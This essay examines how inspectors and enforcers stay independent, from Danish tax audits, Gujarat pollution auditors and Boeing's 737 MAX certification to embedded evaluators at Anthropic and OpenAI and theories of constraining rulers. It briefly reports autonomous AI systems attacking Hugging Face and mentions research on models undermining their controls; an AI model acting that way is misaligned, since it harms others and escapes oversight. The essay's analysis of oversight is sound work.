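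Wartime Denmark was unusual in many other ways, and the crime figures must be rough because there were no police to take reports. The difference between robbery and fraud is still suggestive. Street patrols do little to stop someone from falsifying accounts, and most corporate lawbreaking is more like fraud than robbery.

### When somebody else reports the facts

Tax evasion is a better comparison for companies, and it has been studied in a large experiment. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of 42,784 Danish taxpayers (the figure is from NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

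The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters telling taxpayers that an audit was likely brought in significant extra revenue. Kleven and colleagues conclude that evasion is low in rich countries more because third parties report income than because people are reluctant to cheat.

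The experiment also weakens the argument for rare, huge penalties, which relies on detection being expensive. An employer's report makes a false return easy to spot without a visit from an inspector. This depends on the third party having no strong reason to join in the lie. A factory that measures its own discharges, or a developer that reports on its own models, is more like a taxpayer whose income nobody else reports.

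### Harm too large to punish

Becker's condition has a different problem when a single breach could cause a disaster. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A large developer could probably pay for about $1 billion in damage, but the problem arises when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

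Suppose a company worth $500 billion can spend $2 billion to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society is better off if the company takes the precaution. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and if it looked only at its finances, it would not spend the $2 billion. Raising the penalty above $500 billion would not change this, because the company could not pay the extra amount. If the harm destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody could collect any penalty.

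Managers would suffer in such a disaster too, so they have a reason to be careful even without legal penalties. But they would bear only a small part of a loss that falls on everyone. A manager who feels sure that the system is safe will also not worry much about being punished if it is not.

A legislature can avoid part of the problem by penalizing the skipped precaution instead of the disaster, as both the European and the Californian AI laws do. The penalty then only has to exceed what the company saved by skipping the precaution, and the company can still pay it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that in serious cases the EU's AI Office can also ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, which could cost more than the fine. All of this depends on somebody discovering the breach before the harm occurs, and a skipped test is harder to notice than pollution such as sewage on a beach.

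Some rules bar a company from releasing a product or starting a dangerous activity until an inspector has approved it. The main argument for such rules is that an overworked inspector then delays the company, whereas under after-the-fact enforcement the company would carry on. Penalties are still needed for companies that go ahead without approval. An unapproved public release is easy to notice, but unapproved use of a model inside the company is not.

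Prior approval is expensive for careful and careless companies alike. If a model would bring in €2 billion a year, a three-month wait costs about €500 million in sales, more than eight times the saving in the earlier example. Some of that is also a loss to the people who would have used the model.

Inspectors make mistakes as well. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a check stops 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also 10 percent of the safe ones. It stops 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, and lets 1 dangerous model through. Ignoring the delay to the other models, the check is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous model prevents more than 11 times the harm done by stopping a safe one. The benefit would easily exceed that threshold for a model that could kill thousands of people, but would fall short for one whose worst failure is a bad translation, where after-the-fact penalties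 are probably the better tool.

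## Inspectors who depend on those they inspect

An inspector may find a breach and not report it, especially if the inspected company has power over the inspector. A company that selects its inspector can pick a lenient one. If it also pays the inspector, it may not hire them again after a critical report. It can hide the worst evidence by controlling access, and it can keep others from learning what the inspector found by editing or suppressing the report. A company that can end the contract may not need to do any of this, because the inspector knows that a critical report could lead to dismissal.

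Government agencies can also become dependent on the companies they inspect, even though those companies don't hire them. When a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, this is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want because they can offer politicians votes and money. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry, or rely on it for information. Capture is hard to prove, because a regulator that honestly thinks a rule is too strict will behave much like a captured one. The effects of dependence are easier to show in private auditors, because researchers can repeat the auditors' measurements.

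### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the factory's air and water, and reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the rules barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the Board to withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

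The system still worked badly. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were presumably reporting some measurements they had not taken.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the Board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

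- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees an audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

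Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. This helped to rule out a form of capture in which the Board set the limit where plants could just meet it, because the true readings would then have clustered below the limit too.

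Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant across all pollutants. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants.

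A rough calculation shows why the old safeguards failed. An audit team could serve at most 15 plants a year. Suppose that every plant is equally profitable to the auditor, that a plant drops any auditor who reports a breach, and that an auditor caught lying loses every client. For a team with 15 clients, lying to keep one of them is profitable if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 15. The real chance was probably lower, because the Board treated its review of audits as mostly a formality. Random assignment removes the gain from lying, since the plant can no longer drop the auditor, and re-checks make lies more likely to be caught.

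Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe from the plant. The regulator was willing to cooperate. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the Board approved the changes and had people on the study team.

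### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, under a system that began there in 2009, about 1,500 employees checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected, paid and supervised them, while a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the arrangement.

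Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, faulty data from a single sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (September 2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39 percent reported undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

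The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give the employees who did certification work for the FAA enough independence.

Defenders of delegation reply that the state lacks the manufacturer's expertise. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary backed delegation in January 2020, judging that it had helped make American aviation very safe. These are good arguments for using Boeing's engineers, but weaker ones for letting Boeing's managers choose and supervise them. Under the older system, the engineers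 who did this work reported directly to the FAA. In December 2020 Congress moved partway back toward that system by requiring the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects and by prohibiting managers from interfering with those employees.

Ending delegation would not have solved the whole problem, because the FAA's own employees also depended on Boeing for information about MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group of FAA employees that decided how much training airline pilots needed.

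### Evaluators inside AI companies

Private organizations invited in by the developers do much of the outside inspection of advanced AI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give them more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" after news that the company's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

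Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun receiving such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what they cover.

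Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. A company might also influence an evaluator by promising further access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Even if Anthropic doesn't intend this as influence, SecureBio has a reason not to annoy it.

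Money is less of a problem for METR, which, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. An evaluator that lost these would find its work harder.

### What METR could publish

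METR's record so far suggests that it is willing to criticize the companies that give it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly found that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI that automates research, and five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But a company that had just promised the public independent scrutiny would have found it awkward to drop a well-known critic, so a less prominent evaluator might be more likely to lose access.

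In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR spent about 11 weeks on it, under an agreement separate from the October terms. According to METR's account, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw a wide range of internal data and held about 15 interviews with key staff, although Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

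Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had under the October terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Redactions had mattered much less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

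Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, and it does not apply in Gujarat, where publishing a factory's readings would not help its neighbours to pollute. But it also gives a company a respectable reason to remove embarrassing evidence, and readers cannot tell from a redaction why the company made it.

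The access did reveal something the public could not have found out. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

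### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissals

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

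Transluce does have some protection. It takes no payment, and it will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It will also give its full findings, including those the public cannot read, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But that committee is part of the organization being inspected.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will study for four months whether models try to undermine the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees the six may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the researchers, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry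 it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The choice of questions may matter even more than the access. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to inspection.

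The restrictions on talking to staff drew more attention because of a dispute the month before. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

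The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

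Outsiders cannot settle who is right without seeing what the investigation found. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make inspection harder. Employees who are unsure what the company lets them tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less, unless whistleblower rules clearly protect the conversation. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing the limits it says the three exceeded.

### How AI evaluators compare with the Gujarat auditors

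The published terms meet only part of the Gujarat remedy:

| Gujarat condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else assigns the inspector | No | No |
| The inspected party does not pay | Largely met, apart from free access and usage | Met for fees at Transluce, though OpenAI supplies computing power |
| A second team re-checks the inspector's findings | No | No |
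| Inspectors earn more for accuracy | No | No |

The missing re-checks would be the hardest to supply. Two teams can measure the soot from the same chimney and compare numbers, but no comparable measurement exists for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring this risk and cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment. Publishing more evidence would let other researchers do some of the re-checking. Where a company cannot safely publish the evidence, it could give the same files to a second evaluator, who could report whether they reached the same conclusion.

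Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish plants. In the year before the experiment, the Board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so plants had good reason to reduce pollution once the Board started to receive accurate readings. METR and OpenAI's assessors can warn the public, but only a statutory regulator can impose a fine or order a company to stop.

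Assigning evaluators independently would be easier in principle than in practice. A public body could keep a list of qualified organizations, charge developers a levy to pay them, and decide who inspects whom. But few organizations have the necessary skills, so the body would have little choice, and developers would need a legal duty to admit whichever evaluator it sent. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for the pool themselves, and they had no stake in the factories. A permanent body would face lobbying from the companies being inspected and would itself need oversight.

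## Who enforces the law against its enforcers

A public body that assigned evaluators to AI companies would itself need oversight, and so would whoever oversaw it. If rules bind only where an independent enforcer can punish a breach, then any enforcer needs another one above it to be bound by rules. Since the number of enforcers is finite, nobody would control those at the top. Yet many judges and police officers do follow the law, which suggests that the regress ends somewhere.

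The economist Leonid Hurwicz addressed this puzzle in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard a wife because the guards were no more trustworthy than she was. Plato had been more hopeful some five centuries earlier. A character in his *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought the daily news was enough to show that Plato was wrong. But he also observed that officials enforce many rules fairly well, which Juvenal's cynicism cannot explain.

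### The game on paper and the game people play

Hurwicz distinguishes the legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which contains every move people can actually make, including illegal ones, and what happens afterward. In Gujarat's legal game, auditors measured pollution and reported it, but in the true game they could also make up the numbers, and many did.

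Hurwicz considers enforcement successful when the true game, which includes illegal moves, makes those moves less attractive than legal ones. Some economists argue that a rule needs no enforcement if it leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Hurwicz replies that this argument covers only legal moves. A chess player with no better legal move can still grab the opponent's king.

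The chess example comes from another winner of that year's prize. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, points out that players leave each other's kings alone because cheating would damage their reputations outside the game. He also proposes a test for enforcement: obeying must be each person's best choice as long as everyone else obeys. Hurwicz had considered requiring that obeying be best whatever others do, but thought this too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying when everyone else cheats. But several rival sets of rules could pass Myerson's weaker test in the same society, and so could a custom of taking bribes.

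### Ways the regress might end

Some rules need no human guard. Hurwicz mentions spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit. The spikes can't be bribed, but someone still has to install them and decide which way they point.

Some guardians behave well because they believe in the rules. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" if they also have the power, money or standing to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. They resemble the officials in Hart's theory, who treat the law as a common standard. Hurwicz thought such people might be rare but was sure they existed.

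Ambition can also lead officials to enforce the law against other enforcers. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, and the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Presumably this worked because the people who could promote them disliked corruption. If those people had also been taking bribes, a sting would have hurt the officials' careers.

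High pay can also help keep officials honest. Becker and Stigler calculated in 1974 how much an official must stand to lose for corruption to be unprofitable, and Myerson builds on their result. If an inspector could take a £50,000 bribe with a 10 percent chance of discovery, the inspector must stand to forfeit at least £500,000 in rewards. An employer could recover some of that cost by charging people for the job. But an employer who sells jobs can also profit by convicting honest officials and selling their jobs again, so somebody has to watch the employer.

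Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a ring, where guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are enough if being watched makes people honest, but they could also agree to split the treasure. Myerson adds that watching a watcher is hard, because a guard who checks on a colleague must also know something about whomever that colleague is watching. He concludes that members of a ruling group must hear the evidence against one another together, so that they can all tell whether a judgment was fair.

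In a democracy, voters can act as the final guardians. If the police are corrupt and the elected officials who supervise them do nothing, citizens can vote those officials out. As Hurwicz notes, this works only if the vote is free. It also requires the losers to leave office, and an official who commands the police might refuse.

### A ruler and two groups

The main answer to that worry is that rulers leave office, or obey the law, because too many people would otherwise act together against them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In Weingast's account, limits on officials last only when respecting them serves the officials' own interests.

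A small example shows the difficulty. Groups A and B hold 8 each, and a ruler tries to seize 3 from each. Resisting uses up 1 of a group's holdings and succeeds only if both groups resist. The table shows what A and B end up with, in that order.

| | B resists | B gives in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| A gives in | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

If B gives in, A gets 4 by resisting and 5 by giving in, so A gives in. If B resists, A gets 7 by resisting and 5 by giving in, so A resists. B faces the same choice. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both groups resist and one in which neither does. Both groups prefer the first, but neither can reach it by resisting alone.

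A's choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B will resist with probability q, resisting brings A an average of 7q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 3q. That is more than the 5 A gets from not resisting when q is above one third. The ruler's strength, the groups' wealth and the law are the same in both equilibria, and only the expectations differ.

A ruler who foresees joint resistance has no reason to break the law. Each group then keeps its full payoff of 8 and nobody has to resist, so an outsider might think the ruler obeyed out of respect for the law. No independent agency stands above this ruler, but the population is independent in a way few agencies are, because a ruler cannot dismiss it.

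Now suppose the ruler robs only A. Joint resistance would still save A, but B keeps 8 by staying out and only 7 by joining in, whatever A does, so B stays out. A then gives in, because it keeps 5 that way and only 4 if it resists alone. Joint resistance is no longer an equilibrium. The ruler can give B even more reason to stay out by giving it 1 of the 3 taken from A, which leaves B with 9 and the ruler with 2. Weingast argues that asymmetries among citizens make the problem hard for them to solve without some central coordination.

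B may still help A if it fears being robbed next. Suppose that a ruler who gets away with robbing A will go on to rob B with probability r, and that A will not help B if B stood by. If A resists, B loses 1 by joining in but prevents an expected loss of 3r, so joining is worthwhile when r is above one third. A ruler who wants to rob A therefore has to convince B that B is safe. A reputation for keeping promises, usually a good quality in a ruler, makes this easier.

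### What a written constitution adds

In the example, both groups could see that the ruler had broken the rules, but real cases are often less clear. The ruler may call the seizure an emergency tax, and A may think it illegal but doubt that B agrees. If that doubt pushes q below one third, A gives in even though both groups are angry. A constitution can help by defining in advance the violations that people expect one another to resist. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing about other settings, used the term focal point for anything that draws everyone's attention to one of several equilibria and so can make that one happen. An election result can work the same way, because everyone learns at about the same time that the ruler has lost and ought to go.

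On this account, a constitution's authority comes from shared expectations. Myerson asks what would stop someone from writing different rules on a bigger piece of parchment and acting on them. Others would punish this as treason, but only because they agree on which parchment is the constitution.

Fuller's requirements also have a practical purpose when ordinary people enforce the law. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, model a legal order with no central enforcer, in which people punish violators by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. To do this together, they need a shared way of telling which acts deserve punishment. In the model, an institution can provide one only if it has features such as stability, openness and clarity. Fuller argued that secret or contradictory rules fail as law, and in this model they fail because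 nobody can predict what others will treat as a breach.

Writing the line down is not enough. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2012) that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (2015) that a lasting constitution must also lower the stakes of politics, both for ordinary citizens and for powerful elites. A group that expects to lose everything if its rivals take office may well prefer a ruler who breaks the law on its behalf.

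Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, when the political elite replaced James II with William and Mary. Later work disagrees about why that settlement lasted. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, uses data on 750 members of Parliament and finds that the settlement's achievement lay more in a solid coalition of elites with fairly settled views than in secure property rights, which fits the coordination story reasonably well. Narizny (2019), in *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government*, credits the rise of elites whose income did not depend on favors from the state, and rejects the idea that clever institutions solved a coordination problem.

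The two-group example suggests why such income would matter. If the ruler could punish resistance by cutting off a group's living, a group that resisted might lose 4 instead of 1. Even successful joint resistance would then leave each group with 4, less than the 5 it keeps by giving in, so no constitution could make resistance worthwhile. People may therefore need the means to resist as well as an agreed limit on what the ruler may do.

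### Why rulers need their supporters' trust

Citizens can restrain a ruler from outside, and the people through whom he holds power can restrain him too. In Myerson (2008), *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, a leader needs captains to fight challengers, who arrive at random. The captains fight only if they expect a share of the revenue afterward. Once the leader has won, he can do without them until the next challenge, and no outside authority can make him pay. Captains who foresee this will not fight for him.

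In one of Myerson's examples, ruling brings in 90 a year, and a rival with 30 captains appears every five years on average. The leader needs 30 captains to match the rival, and each wants 2.5 a year, which leaves him 15. With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, keeping his word is worth 100 to him, while cheating all the captains and living on the full 90 until the next challenger overthrows him is worth 360. Because he would gain by cheating, nobody believes his promises and he has no army.

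A leader competing for power gains by creating a body in which his captains meet regularly, find out when he cheats any of them, and can depose him at once. Cheating then brings him nothing, so the captains can trust him. Myerson calls this body a court, in the sense of a king's courtiers.

A formal constitution can draw on this trust. If a leader built up support while promising to obey the constitution, breaking it may alarm his supporters as much as cheating one of them would. But the constitution then protects other people only as far as the supporters care how they are treated. Myerson notes that a leader might cheat people whom the court regards as aliens without losing any of its trust.

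Officials can restrain a ruler without deposing anyone. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) model administrators who put little effort into illegal orders because they may be punished for illegal acts after the ruler falls. Suppose a ruler values a fully implemented illegal policy at 10 and a fully implemented legal alternative at 6. If officials would carry out only half of the illegal policy, it is worth 5, and the ruler does better to choose the legal one. But officials also have to coordinate, because one clerk who works slowly while the rest comply changes little and is easy to punish.

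### Enforcement without a sovereign

Small communities sometimes enforce their own rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, took their title from Hobbes's line but disputed his conclusion. According to a conference version, *Covenants With and Without a Sword: Self-Enforcement is Possible*, fishers, irrigators and herders who share a resource have repeatedly made binding commitments, watched one another and penalized those who broke their word, without an outside authority. Hurwicz notes that Ostrom and her colleagues agreed with Hobbes that enforcement was important and disagreed only about who had to do it.

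This is good evidence against a strict version of the independence claim, because the fishers enforce the rules on one another. It is weaker evidence about governments. Fishers on one lake can often see each other's boats, and one fisher probably couldn't overpower the rest, but in a state a few people command the police and the army.

### When people cannot act together

Secrecy weakens joint resistance even when many people suspect an abuse. Suppose the ruler takes the 3 from each group by quietly draining its pension fund. A finds out, thinks there is an even chance that B has too, and is 60 percent confident that B would resist if it knew. Then q is 30 percent, just below the threshold, and A gives in. Telling each group privately may not be enough, because each also needs to know that the other knows, so publishing the accounts would do more.

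Abuse is harder to hide from a small group that meets regularly. In Myerson's court, even one courtier's unexpected absence can warn the others. A ruler can respond by spreading suspicion so that supporters dare not talk to each other, which is how Myerson interprets Stalin's terror. His model implies that such tyrannies should be rare, because nobody would knowingly help a future tyrant take power. He attributes those that do occur to early supporters who misjudged their leader. He may be right, but this did not protect those supporters, and the Soviet party elite gained secure privileges only after Stalin died.

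Divided populations are vulnerable for the same reason that B stayed out when the ruler robbed only A. Rulers have sometimes extended protection to more people because they needed their support. Myerson cites military competition, from ancient Greece to modern Europe, which pushed states to grant wider political rights to win the loyalty of larger forces.

A ruler who needs fewer people has less reason to make such concessions. Suppose the ruler in the example grows strong enough to defeat A and B together. Each group then loses 3 if it gives in and 4 if it resists, so both give in, however clearly the constitution marks the line and however much they trust each other. Myerson's captains likewise lose their power over the ruler if the ruler can beat challengers without them. His argument assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenge it cannot survive without voluntary help. That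 has been a fairly safe assumption while rulers depended on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors who might refuse, but AI that did their work could make it less safe.

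## How police and security services come to break the law

A police force may obey the law without an independent enforcer above it if enough people would act together against it when it broke the law, but often they do not. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, the United States under Prohibition and Russia since the 1990s all had written rules limiting their police, and in each country the police escaped those rules in a different way.

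### Germany: a decree, a court ruling and a statute

Before 1933, Germans could challenge police measures in the administrative courts. *National and Regional Foundations*, a study of how the Gestapo developed, describes clear constitutional limits on the political police in Prussia, the largest German state.

These limits disappeared in steps. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building, President Paul von Hindenburg used his constitutional power to issue emergency decrees to suspend personal liberty, freedom of the press and protection against house searches, among other rights. The police could then imprison the government's opponents without charge. In March, parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it.

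The administrative courts could still have obstructed the Gestapo, the secret police that grew out of Prussia's political police, until May 1935, when the Prussian High Court of Administration held that the Gestapo was a special police authority outside their jurisdiction. Anyone with a complaint could appeal only to the next level up within the Gestapo, according to PHDN's transcript of the Nuremberg trial (1945), in which an American prosecutor cited the decision. The Gestapo law of 10 February 1936 put the exemption into a statute. According to the same transcript, the law also gave the Gestapo the duty to combat all tendencies hostile to the state.

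The government made no secret of the law. Within four days a New Zealand newspaper had carried the news that even provincial governors must obey the secret police, in Press' *Nazi Secret Police* (1936). An officer who imprisoned somebody without trial was now often acting within German law as the courts understood it, because the government had changed the law to fit what its police did. (Fuller would have replied that this was no longer law.)

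Courts for ordinary disputes stayed open in Nazi Germany. Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer and Social Democrat, practised in Berlin until he had to flee in 1938. In *The Dual State* (1941), he argued that two states operated side by side. The "normative state" consisted of statutes, courts and the officials who applied them, and it kept contracts and property secure for Germans whom the regime did not threaten. The "prerogative state" used arbitrary power and violence without legal limits.

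Morris, in *The Origins of the Nazi Dual State*, traces the idea to one of Fraenkel's own cases. Fraenkel won in court on procedure, but the ruling had no practical effect because the Gestapo could set aside any judgment it disliked. Germans therefore kept their legal rights only while the Gestapo took no interest in the matter. A company could sue a late supplier in the same city where the police held prisoners whom no judge could free, so working commercial courts are poor evidence that a country's police obey the law.

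Historians still discuss how much the normative state mattered. A review on the LSE blog (2018) describes Jens Meierhenrich's view that some legal norms and institutions survived in restricted form and still mattered at the margins. *Fraenkel's Dual State*, an article on labour law under the Nazis, finds that the boundary between the two states moved over time, as the administration increasingly steered the courts that had once supervised it.

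The criminal police, like the Gestapo, had this freedom. They could hold people in "preventive arrest" with no appeal, lawyer or court review. USHMM's *Arrests without Warrant or Judicial Review* reports that more than 12,000 of these prisoners were in concentration camps by the end of 1939, not counting those held by the Gestapo.

The judges of the High Court of Administration were among the few people with formal power to object, and they gave up that power before any statute required them to. Even if a different ruling in 1935 had not stopped the Gestapo, it would have forced the government to overrule its own court in public, which could have shown other officials that somebody was willing to object.

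### The Soviet Union: quotas for executions

Article 127 of the *1936 Constitution of the USSR* prohibited arrest without a court's decision or the approval of a procurator, a state prosecutor. A later Soviet law, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Court System*, repeated the constitution's guarantee that judges were "independent and subject only to the law". Procurators were independent only of local bodies. Under Article 117, as translated in *Constitution (Basic Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, they all answered to one person, the Procurator of the USSR.

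Less than eight months after the constitution came into force, Nikolai Ezhov, head of the security police (the NKVD), signed the secret Order No. 00447. It targeted criminals, "anti-Soviet elements" and former kulaks (peasants the state had earlier dispossessed as too rich). According to *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography of Ezhov, the quotas required the regions to shoot 75,950 people and send 193,000 to camps within four months. Panels of three, called troikas, passed the sentences. They usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the regional Communist Party secretary and a procurator.

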